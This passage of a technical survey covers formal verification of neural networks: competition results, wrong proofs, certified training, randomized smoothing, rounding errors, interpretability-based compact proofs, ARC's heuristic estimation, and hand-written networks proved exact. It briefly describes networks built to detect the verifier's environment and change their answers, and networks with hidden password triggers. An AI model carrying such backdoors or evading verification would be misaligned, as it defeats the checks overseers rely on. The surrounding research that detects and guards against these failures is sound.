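|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |

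The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of them let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are less than a thousandth of its size but much harder to verify. Transformers, the kind of network on which language models are built, multiply computed values by one another and use functions that are harder to approximate with straight lines than a ReLU is. The transformer set already uses unusually shallow and narrow networks to give verifiers a chance. However, the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets leave out photographs that simple bound propagation can handle, so verifiers could settle a larger share of all photographs than the table suggests.

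The traffic-sign networks round many of their internal values to 1 or −1, so their scores jump as the input changes. All 36 answers in the table are counterexamples, and no tool proved any property of these networks. The lack of proofs may only mean that the networks are not robust, because nobody knows whether the properties hold in the other nine problems.

### Wrong proofs

The competition detects a false claim of proof only if someone finds an input that contradicts it. In 2025, the tool NNV claimed to have proved 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties and took first place on that set. Yet α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. NNV lost no points under the strict rules, but when the organisers recounted and accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth, they judged 19 of its answers wrong. NNV's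 developers state that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the result.

The 2026 results for the vision transformers deserve similar caution. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN received 61.5. ACT's results may be correct, but it lost points for ten answers on other sets. The designers of this set had also removed almost every property that their own attacks could refute, so the organisers would probably not have noticed a false result. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) note in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the verifier Marabou had already given unsound results on these networks, because a solver it relied on could report that no counterexample existed when one did.

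One remedy is to plant counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss and check which tools still report a proof. The 2026 competition included 60 problems from a set built for this. NeuralSAT lost points on eight of them and α,β-CROWN on one.

### Training networks to be verifiable

The seL4 developers made their kernel easier to verify by giving up some features of C. Certified training similarly makes neural networks easier to verify. Ordinary training runs the network on a photograph and adjusts the weights to improve the correct label's score. Certified training computes bounds on the scores for all images within ε of the photograph and adjusts the weights to improve the worst case those bounds allow. This makes the network more robust and the bounds tighter.

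Simple intervals usually work better for training than straight lines, even though their limits are looser. Jovanović and colleagues, in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, traced this partly to discontinuities in the straight-line limits. A common quick rule for straight lines sets α to 0 if the ReLU's input can go further below zero than above it, and to 1 otherwise. A tiny change in the weights can switch α and make the limit jump, and training by small steps works poorly when that happens.

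Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained with a recent method that combines interval bounds with adversarial examples. These are the results for the four CIFAR-10 networks. Certified accuracy is the share of 10,000 test photographs that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved it robust within 1,000 seconds per photograph.

| ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
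|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The best ordinary networks label more than 99% of these photographs correctly, so requiring proofs greatly reduces accuracy. A classifier that is wrong more than 40% of the time is too inaccurate to deploy, even if its answers are provably stable.

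The undecided cases also make it hard to compare networks. For ε = 2/255, the true robust share is between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network, so either could be more robust. The wide network's 1,433 undecided photographs alone took about 17 days of computing, adding up their individual running times.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a further weakness. Verifiers take properties written in a formal language, but methods for training networks to satisfy a property start from an informal statement of it, so the network may be trained for a different property from the one verified.

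### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for networks of any size because it ignores how the network works inside. It replaces the network with a vote, which classifies an image by adding random noise to many copies of it, running the network on each copy and taking the most common label. Each colour value has independent noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

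Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard theorem in 2019. Suppose "cat" wins a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Then "cat" still wins for every change to the image whose length is less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If p = 0.84, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1, so σ = 0.5 gives R ≈ 0.5.

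The theorem holds because the noisy copies of an image overlap heavily with those of a slightly changed image. In the worst case, the network outputs "cat" on exactly one side of a flat boundary and the change moves the image straight towards that boundary. A change of length d then reduces the share of "cat" from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. So Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the network's weights are. The noise therefore provides the property Parnas wanted, that small changes have correspondingly small effects.

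However, nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph, and each certificate had up to one chance in a thousand of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, R cannot exceed about 3.8σ at that level of confidence. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the copies harder to recognise. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so anyone relying on it must run the network many times for every photograph they classify.

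On ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images for R = 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a second network to remove the noise before classifying. No verifier that bounds the output certifies close to that share of photographs of this size. But a radius of 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, it changes each by about a third of 1/255. To cover every change of up to 2/255 in each value, R would have to be about 3.

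### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Apart from such sampling, most of these proofs concern networks that calculate with exact real numbers. Computers round numbers, which can cause errors both in the verifier's calculations and in the network when someone runs it.

In 2021, Jia and Rinard showed that this can produce false guarantees. They changed the brightness of a photograph until a complete verifier could only just prove the network robust around it. Near that limit, they found altered photographs within the permitted distance that the network, as actually run, labelled differently, even though the verifier had proved that none existed.

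A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so that the true real-number result lies between them. PyRAT does this on ordinary processors, but its developers don't claim that it does so on the graphics processors it uses for large networks. Szász and colleagues showed that this precaution isn't enough. In their example, a sum comes to 1 when added in one order and 0 in another. The order that gives 1 involves no rounding, so a verifier that uses it finds that the result is exactly 1. That is correct for real numbers, but the deployed network may add in the other order and get 0. Szász and colleagues fooled every verifier they tested by building networks that use such differences to detect where they are running and then change their answers.

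Those networks were malicious, and Jia and Rinard had to search for the photographs they used. With ordinary networks, rounding matters mostly when two scores are almost equal. In the 2025 competition, for example, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, which the organisers had not seen in earlier years. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, the number of answers they judged wrong for one tool, SobolBox, rose from 55 to 437. SobolBox relies on sampling, and its developer describes its claims of proof as unsound, so the increase reflects that tool more than verifiers in general.

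Aviation regulators would take the objection seriously even without malicious networks. Urban and Miné explain that the regulators' standard accepts a proof about a program's source code as evidence about the machine code only if the translation between them is certified too. A proof about real numbers is one step further from what the computer does.

The simplest way to account for rounding is to require a proof that "cat" leads by more than rounding could change. The proof then also holds for the network as it actually runs. When a computer adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 3,072 terms whose absolute values add up to 300, that is about 0.055. This method works well for shallow networks, but in deep ones each layer can magnify the previous layer's errors, and a worst-case estimate multiplies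 from layer to layer as the Lipschitz constants do.

Another response is to verify the code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 test problems written as complete C programs, from single functions such as the ReLU to whole networks, so that tools for verifying ordinary software can work on them. Such a tool can reason about each rounded operation in the order the program performs it. The proof applies to that program, but not to a faster version that adds numbers in a different order on a graphics processor.

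Errors in the verifier are easier to deal with, because a separate program can check its proofs. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can always multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. The verifier only has to supply the multipliers, and a checker can do the sum exactly. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote such a checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. The checker would expose false claims like the ones in the competition, but the proofs it checks are still about real numbers.

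The most thorough solution is to avoid rounding in the network. If every number in the computation is a whole number small enough for the format to store, each addition is exact and the order of additions doesn't matter. For some networks, a theorem guarantees that checks in 32-bit arithmetic are exact, as a later section explains. Ordinary trained classifiers don't have this property. Engineers can convert many of them to whole-number arithmetic, but would then have to verify the converted network.

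## Small trained transformers: proofs that use what the network has learned to do

A trained network is divided into layers, but nobody has found contracts for the layers that guarantee enough. Someone might be able to write such contracts if training gives the layers definite jobs and those jobs can be identified. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify them by reverse-engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow.

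In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such findings to shorten proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Unlike "cat", "largest" has an exact definition, so the specification is complete. The networks have no practical use, since one line of code does the task perfectly. They chose a simple task to find out whether anyone can reason about a trained network's behaviour on all inputs with less work than trying every input.

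### What the networks learned

Each of these transformers has one layer and no ReLUs. The layer gives each of the four numbers an attention score, which depends on that number and on the last number in the input. It raises e to the power of each attention score and divides each result by their sum, which gives four weights that add up to 1. Each number has its own effect on the scores of the 64 possible answers, and the layer averages these effects using the weights. The network then adds a small direct contribution from the last number and outputs the answer with the highest score.

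Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and then confirmed that all 151 work the same way. The attention score hardly depends on the last number. It rises by about 1.24 each time the number being scored goes up by one, so each number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. If the input is 10, 30, 57 and 60, then 60 gets about 41 times the weight of 57. The other two get almost nothing, so 60 has about 98% of the total weight.

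The rest of the mechanism is copying. A number with a large weight raises its own score as an answer more than it raises any other score, so the network answers 60. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in one input in 7,000. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of inputs.

### From brute force to a shorter proof

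Each proof gives a lower bound on accuracy, the share of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs that the network answers correctly. It starts with a general theorem that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular network completes the proof. This run makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They devised 102 such calculations. After retraining a network, one only has to run the calculation again, though the bound will be poor if the new network works differently.

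The simplest calculation runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

A much shorter one relies on the fact that the layer averages separate effects. Take the input 10, 30, 60, 20 and a wrong answer, say 59. Each number in the input pushes the score of 59 up or down relative to that of 60. The weights all share one divisor, so only the sum of the undivided pushes matters. Let c(n) be the undivided push from the number n, including its share of the direct contribution. The network then prefers 60 to 59 exactly when

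c(10) + c(30) + c(60) + c(20) < 0

Suppose we already know that the network prefers 60 to 59 on the two simpler inputs 10, 10, 60, 20 and 30, 30, 60, 20. Then

2c(10) + c(60) + c(20) < 0 and 2c(30) + c(60) + c(20) < 0

Adding these and halving the result gives the first inequality, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations. The order of the numbers also has a slight effect, so the calculation assumes the worst order.

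This calculation also stores and reuses intermediate results, so it needs only about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. It proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. The actual average is 4.6 percentage points higher, because the calculation can't confirm some of the network's correct answers. Gross and colleagues used the same method on networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, for which brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. It proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

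That proof uses the network's design but little of what the network learned in training. The next proof relies on the learned mechanism. Because attention rises with size, any number well below the largest gets little weight. The proof therefore doesn't need a separate check for each value of the third number. With a gap of, say, 4, one check can assume the worst case for all values at least 4 below the largest number. If the largest is 60, that check covers all values of the third number from 0 to 56. This reduces the work to about 2²¹ operations, but the proved accuracy falls to 70.2%.

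The quick way to find the worst case of a sum is to find the worst case of each term separately. The result can be too pessimistic, because the same number may take different values in different terms. Intervals had this problem with x in relu(x) − relu(x − 1). Gross and colleagues reduce the error by moving the average of one term into the other before they separate them. This step raises the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

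### Small errors without structure

The attention scores form a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number being scored. The strongest pattern in the table is that larger numbers get higher scores, whatever the last number is. This pattern is about 600 times stronger than the next strongest, so an even shorter proof could use it in place of the full table and bound the remainder.

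The network stores the table as the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues wanted to avoid the heavy computation of multiplying them out, so they removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, calculated the effect of those patterns exactly, and looked for a limit on the product of the remainders that could be computed quickly. The remainders look like noise. This noise can shift two scores in the same row relative to each other, and in the network they studied most closely, the true maximum shift is 1.85. On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 from one number to the next, so the noise is too small to reverse their order.

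Proving that it is harmless is much harder. A standard limit on how much a matrix can stretch a list of numbers gives 10.7 if one multiplies the four remainders first, and 43 if one applies it to each remainder separately and multiplies the results. Another measure of a matrix's size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, takes less computation. By this measure, the four remainders have sizes of about 10, 4, 4 and 10. The product of the unrounded sizes is 1,932, and the resulting limit on the shift is 2,732. The scores span only about 440 from the number 0 to the number 63, so this limit is too loose to prove even that the network gives more weight to 63 than to 0.

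Gross and colleagues found a better method that gives 5.67, but it still multiplies some of the matrices together. The version that handles each matrix separately gives 97. The last two rows of this table show the effect on accuracy, averaged over the 151 networks:

| What the calculation does | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
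| Treats all small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also replaces the attention table with its main patterns | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Also limits the noise one matrix at a time | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last two calculations save no work on networks this small. They wouldn't save much on larger ones yet either, because the copying part of the proof still requires a full matrix multiplication. Gross and colleagues knew that the network copies numbers, but they couldn't describe the copying mechanism briefly enough to shorten that part.

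The limits on the separate matrices are true contracts, and multiplying them is a valid compositional proof. But this proof has to allow for the noise from each matrix coming out in exactly the direction that the next matrix magnifies most. In reality the directions are unrelated and most of the noise cancels. The only known way to prove this is to examine the matrices together, which contracts are supposed to make unnecessary. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't compound.

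This problem does not arise in seL4, because a kernel function that meets its contract, such as leaving the scheduler's queues intact, passes no error on for the next function to magnify. A description of what a trained layer does is only approximately true, so every layer adds some error. In these transformers, that error spoiled the proof even within one layer.

The experiments support the idea that understanding helps. Among proofs of the same kind, networks whose attention tables were closer to a single pattern tended to get better bounds. But the relationship was loose, and in the clearest case the strength of the pattern accounted for about 40% of the variation.

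### Modular addition, groups and a small language model

Later work applied the method to networks with ReLUs. A favourite test is addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer trained on this task:

1. The network represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, for five frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
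2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b).
3. For each possible answer c, it adds up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies and chooses the c with the largest sum.

For the right answer, every cosine is 1. A single frequency may barely separate the right answer from a wrong one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. The same answer gets −0.99 with k = 35, so its total is well below 5.

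These steps are the nearest thing to contracts between the parts of a trained network. The first part must produce certain sines and cosines, and the second must combine them in a certain way. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* proposes axioms that a description of a network's steps must satisfy, both at each step and as a whole. But the steps produce continuous values that never match the description exactly, so one has to round them before the step-by-step axioms make sense.

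According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), earlier studies had not explained the ReLU layer in the middle of this algorithm. They either treated it as a black box or listed its outputs for every input, which is impossible for larger problems. The paper explains the layer as a form of numerical integration, in which the network approximates an integral with a finite sum.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to test explanations of networks that learn the operation of a mathematical group, such as addition modulo 113. Two earlier papers had offered explanations of such networks, but both missed much of the networks' internal structure. A more complete explanation led to good bounds on accuracy for a large share of the networks. Many of those for which it gave no useful bound turned out to work differently. Testing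 explanations may be the best use of compact proofs so far. A computer can quickly check all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, so a compact proof isn't needed to establish accuracy, but attempting one can reveal that an explanation is wrong or incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because the tightness of the bound measures how accurate an explanation is, and the length of the proof measures how simple the explanation is.

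In all this work, people had to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate the step. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the values in all layers of the first as combinations of a small number of features. The proof follows the features from layer to layer and keeps a limit ε on the error of the description:

new ε = K × old ε + error added at this layer

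where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.1, the limit is 0.7 after three layers and over 100 after ten.

For a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the resulting bound is useful within a single layer of ReLUs but not for the whole model. Part of the error arises where several features act on the same ReLU, because their joint effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's share of the input to an average ReLU from 30% to 60%, and the description stayed about as accurate. A description with fewer interactions is a step towards separate contracts, but there is still no useful bound for the whole model.

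Progress of this kind depends on interpretability, which has had setbacks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful problems. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists two open questions: what it means to understand a network mechanistically, and how far to trust one description when several explain the same behaviour.

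### Extracting code from a network

A different approach is to extract the algorithm from the network, write it as ordinary code and prove the code correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark gave binary addition as an example. His group trained a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and passes a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. An automatic tool analysed the trained network and produced a Python program for the same task. The group then rewrote this program in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including numbers much longer than any in the training data. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents the method, and *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) takes a similar approach to the attention part of transformers.

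The proof about the code is easy to reconstruct. The program works from right to left. At each position, it adds the two digits and the carry, writes down the last binary digit of the total and carries the rest. After n steps, the number written so far plus 2ⁿ times the carry equals the sum of the numbers formed by the last n digits of each input. Each step preserves this relation, just as each pass through Dijkstra's loop preserved the remainder.

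However, the theorem about the program applies to the network only if someone also proves that the two always agree, and comparing them on examples doesn't prove this. Such a proof might be possible for addition. Suppose the network stores the carry as a number close to 0 or 1. A contract for one step could then require that if the stored carry is within 0.1 of the right value, the step outputs the right digit and leaves the next carry within 0.1 of its right value. A verifier that bounds the output could check all eight combinations of four digit pairs and two carries, and the result would hold for numbers of any length.

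This contract can hold only if each step pulls the stored carry back towards 0 or 1, as a digital circuit restores its voltages. If each step instead multiplied the error by 1.1, an initial error of 0.001 would exceed 0.1 after 49 steps. The network would then be correct on short numbers but could fail on long ones, even though the extracted program is correct on both.

Tegmark proposes discarding the network and running the program instead. He argues that neural networks are good at learning but aren't needed in the finished product. The proof then applies to the code that runs, so it no longer matters whether the program matches the network.

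Extracted code can be proved correct only if someone can write its specification. Addition is easy to specify, but a language model can then write the program and its proof directly, as with the Lean version of zlib. Extraction would be most valuable where a network has learned something that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising cats, but those tasks usually have no specification. Tegmark expects most of the weights in a large language model to store facts rather than algorithms. Separating the two would leave less code to verify, but his example doesn't show that anyone can do it.

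### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, concluded from it that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways that play no role in its behaviour. Ruling these out means proving that something has no structure, which is notoriously difficult. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it.

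ARC proposes to assume that there is no structure until someone points it out, and to calculate a best estimate on that basis, which it calls a heuristic explanation. The noise in the attention table shows how much this can help. Multiplying the sizes of the four remainders gave an upper limit of 1,932 on the size of their product. If their entries were independent random numbers, most of the effects would cancel. The lists passed between the matrices have 32 entries, so the expected size would be 1,932 / 32^1.5 ≈ 11. The true size is about 12. ARC reports that its heuristic explanation of the same transformers came much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs did.

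A heuristic estimate lacks the soundness of a proof, so it can be wrong, and it can make a network look safer than it is. If someone has trained a network to misbehave whenever a certain password appears, an estimate that assumes no such structure will miss it. ARC hopes to avoid this by building the explanation while the network trains, so that it includes each piece of structure, including hidden triggers, as training adds it.

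ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by adding the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the fact it explains. Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight yes-or-no inputs that always outputs "true". Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs contributes one bit of surprise. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR adds one bit but makes "true" the more likely output, so the total falls to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit also computes the exact opposite of the other half, so the output is "X or not X", which is always true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and removes all the remaining surprise. Here the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't require that in general.

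In *Competing with sampling*, ARC set itself a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every kind of network should have a method that estimates its average output from its weights at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computing. The method may use an explanation of the network, which can be as long as the network and unreadable to people. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a case. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

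ARC requires these methods to be "mechanistic", meaning that they deduce a network's output from its structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network returned 1 on a hundred tested inputs and nothing in its known structure explained why, a mechanistic method would not justify any conclusion about other inputs. This requirement is similar to Dijkstra's objection to testing.

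The main result so far concerns networks with random weights. If a ReLU's input follows a standard normal distribution, one can calculate its average output, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4, without running anything. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC extends such calculations through several layers by treating the values in each layer as roughly normal and tracking the most important deviations. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also estimated some probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect with similar effort. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements.

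The method doesn't yet work for trained networks, because training creates the kind of structure that it ignores. Dividing a trained network into simple pieces won't be enough either. Winer (2026) points out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that a network can be deceptive even though no single neuron can be, because deception would lie in how the neurons interact. ARC therefore looks for pieces that are both simple and independent, whereas contracts don't require the parts to be independent.

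ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It had hoped to replace the word with something exact by proving a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic method always does strictly better than sampling. Researchers could then have searched for methods that beat sampling, a property that AI systems can work with. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample refutes one precise form of the conjecture and makes the main form very likely false. The matching sampling principle is weaker and remains open.

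## Networks written by a language model and proved exact

Trained networks have been hard to verify in every case so far. The difficulty could come from the form of a neural network, with its layers of weighted sums and ReLUs, or from training, which sets the weights without anyone deciding what each one is for. A network whose weights were written deliberately separates these two possible causes, because it has the same form but was never trained.

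*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) examines 15 networks, each written in a single session by a model from Anthropic's Claude family. The model received a plain-language specification and a fixed architecture, and wrote a short Python program that sets every weight without examples or training. The paper proves 12 of the 15 networks exact, meaning that each gives the right answer on every input in a stated domain, in the rounded arithmetic it runs in. One of the 12 first needed a single constant corrected. Of the other three, one calculates income tax to within $1.90, and two solve statistical problems that have no exact answer.

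The practice had been named "weight-space programming" only weeks earlier. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write small game-playing networks that outplayed networks trained for 100 million steps. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) pointed out that some of the eight experiments in *Sparks* covered thousands of trials, while others rested on three or four correct answers to toy problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted proofs, which even thousands of trials do not provide.

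A model might have seen circuits for familiar tasks during training, so the researchers also generated 30 new specifications with random details: ten check-digit schemes, ten routing tables, five calendars and five tax schedules. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a network for each. It was not allowed to run the network before submitting it, and only the first submission counted. The researchers proved 25 of the 30 networks exact. The other five, for the tax schedules, were not exact, but they were off by at most 11 cents at every whole dollar up to $2 million, within the $1 limit set in advance. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, met the same standards on 23 of the 30. Because the specifications were new examples of familiar kinds of problem, the models could not have recalled a particular circuit for them, but may have recalled the general technique.

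### The card-number checksum

Card issuers choose the last digit of a card number so that the number passes a checksum called the Luhn algorithm. To check a 16-digit number, one doubles every second digit, starting with the first, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The number is valid if the total of all 16 values is a multiple of 10. Under the same rule, the four-digit number 2675 would be valid, because 4 + 6 + 5 + 5 = 20.

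The network has ten inputs for each position, one of which is 1 to mark the digit there. Its first layer gives each digit in each position its value in the checksum as a weight, so every hidden unit receives the total S minus a constant of its own. The output layer can then combine three units into a bump:

relu(S − N + 1) − 2 × relu(S − N) + relu(S − N − 1)

This bump is 1 if S = N and 0 for every other whole number S. Adding one bump for each multiple of 10 from 0 to 140 gives 1 for a valid number and 0 for an invalid one. The network deliberately uses narrow spikes of the kind that random tests tend to miss.

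Trying all 10¹⁶ possible strings of digits would take about four months, even at a billion strings per second. But the hidden units depend on the digits only through S, a whole number from 0 to 144, because each of the 16 positions adds at most 9. The proof therefore works through the positions one at a time and keeps only the distinct totals. There are 10 possible totals after one digit, 19 after two, and 145 after all 16. Checking the output once for each of these 145 totals covers all 10¹⁶ strings and takes about a tenth of a second.

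The checker computes the hidden values from the actual weights, without assuming that the construction is correct, and keeps them alongside the remainder that the specification requires. If one weight were wrong, the same total could occur with different hidden values, and the checker would find and test the extra states too.

### Shortest paths in graphs of any size

Another network finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point of a graph whose edges have whole-number lengths from 1 to 5. Each point stores a closeness c, which begins at 4,096 for the starting point and 0 for all others. In every round, each point looks at its neighbours, subtracts the length of the connecting edge from each neighbour's closeness, and takes the best result, m. It then replaces c with

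relu(c) + relu(m − c)

which, since c is never negative, is simply the larger of c and m. At the end, the network outputs 4,096 − c.

Suppose an edge of length 2 leads from the start to A, one of length 1 from A to B, and one of length 5 from the start to B. After one round, A has the value 4,094 and B has 4,091. In the next round, the path through A raises B's value to 4,094 − 1 = 4,093, so the network gives B a distance of 3.

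A computer first checked that the update returns the larger of c and m for all of the about 17 million pairs of whole numbers that can occur. The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of rounds. After t rounds, each point's closeness is 4,096 minus the length of the shortest route with at most t edges, or 0 if that is negative. Every round preserves this relation, so the result holds for graphs of any size, as long as the number of rounds is at least the number of points minus one.

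In the small transformers that find the largest number, errors from separate matrices could compound. Here each round has exactly zero error, so errors cannot compound, and a contract for one round is enough for any number of rounds.

The proof also shows where the network fails. Closeness can't fall below 0, so the network outputs 4,096 for every distance above 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues correctly predicted that the first error would come at a distance of 4,097 on a chain of edges of length 1, and at the 820th edge on a chain of edges of length 5, where the distance goes from 4,095 to 4,100. The network had earlier passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points, but no distance in such a graph can exceed 199 × 5 = 995, so those tests couldn't have revealed the limit.

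### When 32-bit sums are exact

These arguments are about whole numbers, but the networks run in float32, the common 32-bit floating-point format. A proof about exact numbers can fail for a network that rounds, as happened with the image classifiers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem with a simple condition.

Float32 can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly, but not 2²⁴ + 1. The computer adds up a unit's weighted sum without rounding error, in any order, if the absolute values of the terms, including the added constant, total at most 2²⁴ for every permitted input. Every partial sum is then a whole number no larger in size than 2²⁴, which float32 stores exactly. The ReLU returns either the final sum or zero, so the same argument applies to the next layer. Weights such as 0.75 are also allowed if one counts in quarters instead of ones.

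A sum whose result depends on the order of its terms fails the condition. For example, the absolute values of the terms in 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ add up to more than 33 million. The checksum network stays far below the limit, at 289 in its first layer and 44,405 in its second.

The condition assumes that the machine uses float32 at every step. Graphics processors often switch to shorter formats for speed, and some fast methods for convolution compute different intermediate values. In 16-bit arithmetic, the shortest-path network is wrong after a single edge. Between 2,048 and 4,096, the usual 16-bit format can store only even numbers, so it has to round 4,095.

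Two of the networks use weights such as 0.01, which no binary fraction equals exactly, so the researchers calculated a limit on the rounding error instead. The network that reads Roman numerals is off by at most 0.0088 before it rounds to a whole number, and only an error of 0.5 could change its answer. The tax network is within about two cents of the correct tax in exact arithmetic, but the worst-case rounding error raises that to $1.90. Most of the rounding error comes from subtracting a large constant and adding it back, which the network does to separate single from joint filers.

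### Changing one weight

The network that needed a correction gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. Claude wrote one constant from memory as 4 instead of 5, a difference of a single bit in float32. This error made the network's answer wrong by one day for all of the roughly 292,000 dates.

Dijkstra's point about program text therefore holds for these weights too. The network's scores vary continuously with the weights, but continuity does not guarantee that typing the wrong whole number will change the scores only slightly.

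To measure how often such changes matter, Bhattacharjee and colleagues mutated weights as others had mutated software. They made 200 altered copies of each of four networks, and in each copy they changed one weight by setting it to zero, adding or subtracting 1, or reversing its sign. They then checked every copy exactly, and 567 of the 800 were no longer exact. Many of the harmless changes were in the checksum network, where only about three in ten hidden units affect the output.

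They also gave each changed network 20,000 random inputs. These tests missed 42 of the 567 faulty networks:

| Network | Changes that broke it (of 200) | Missed by random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 186 | 0 |
| Day of the week | 172 | 1 |
| Packet routing | 158 | 29 |
| Card checksum | 51 | 12 |

The routing network sends data packets to one of several exits according to the leading bits of a 32-bit address. A weight may matter only for addresses that begin with one particular sequence of 20 bits, or about one address in a million. A test on 20,000 random addresses has about a 2% chance of including one of these. Dijkstra's objection to testing therefore applies to a network with 226 non-zero weights as much as to his multiplier.

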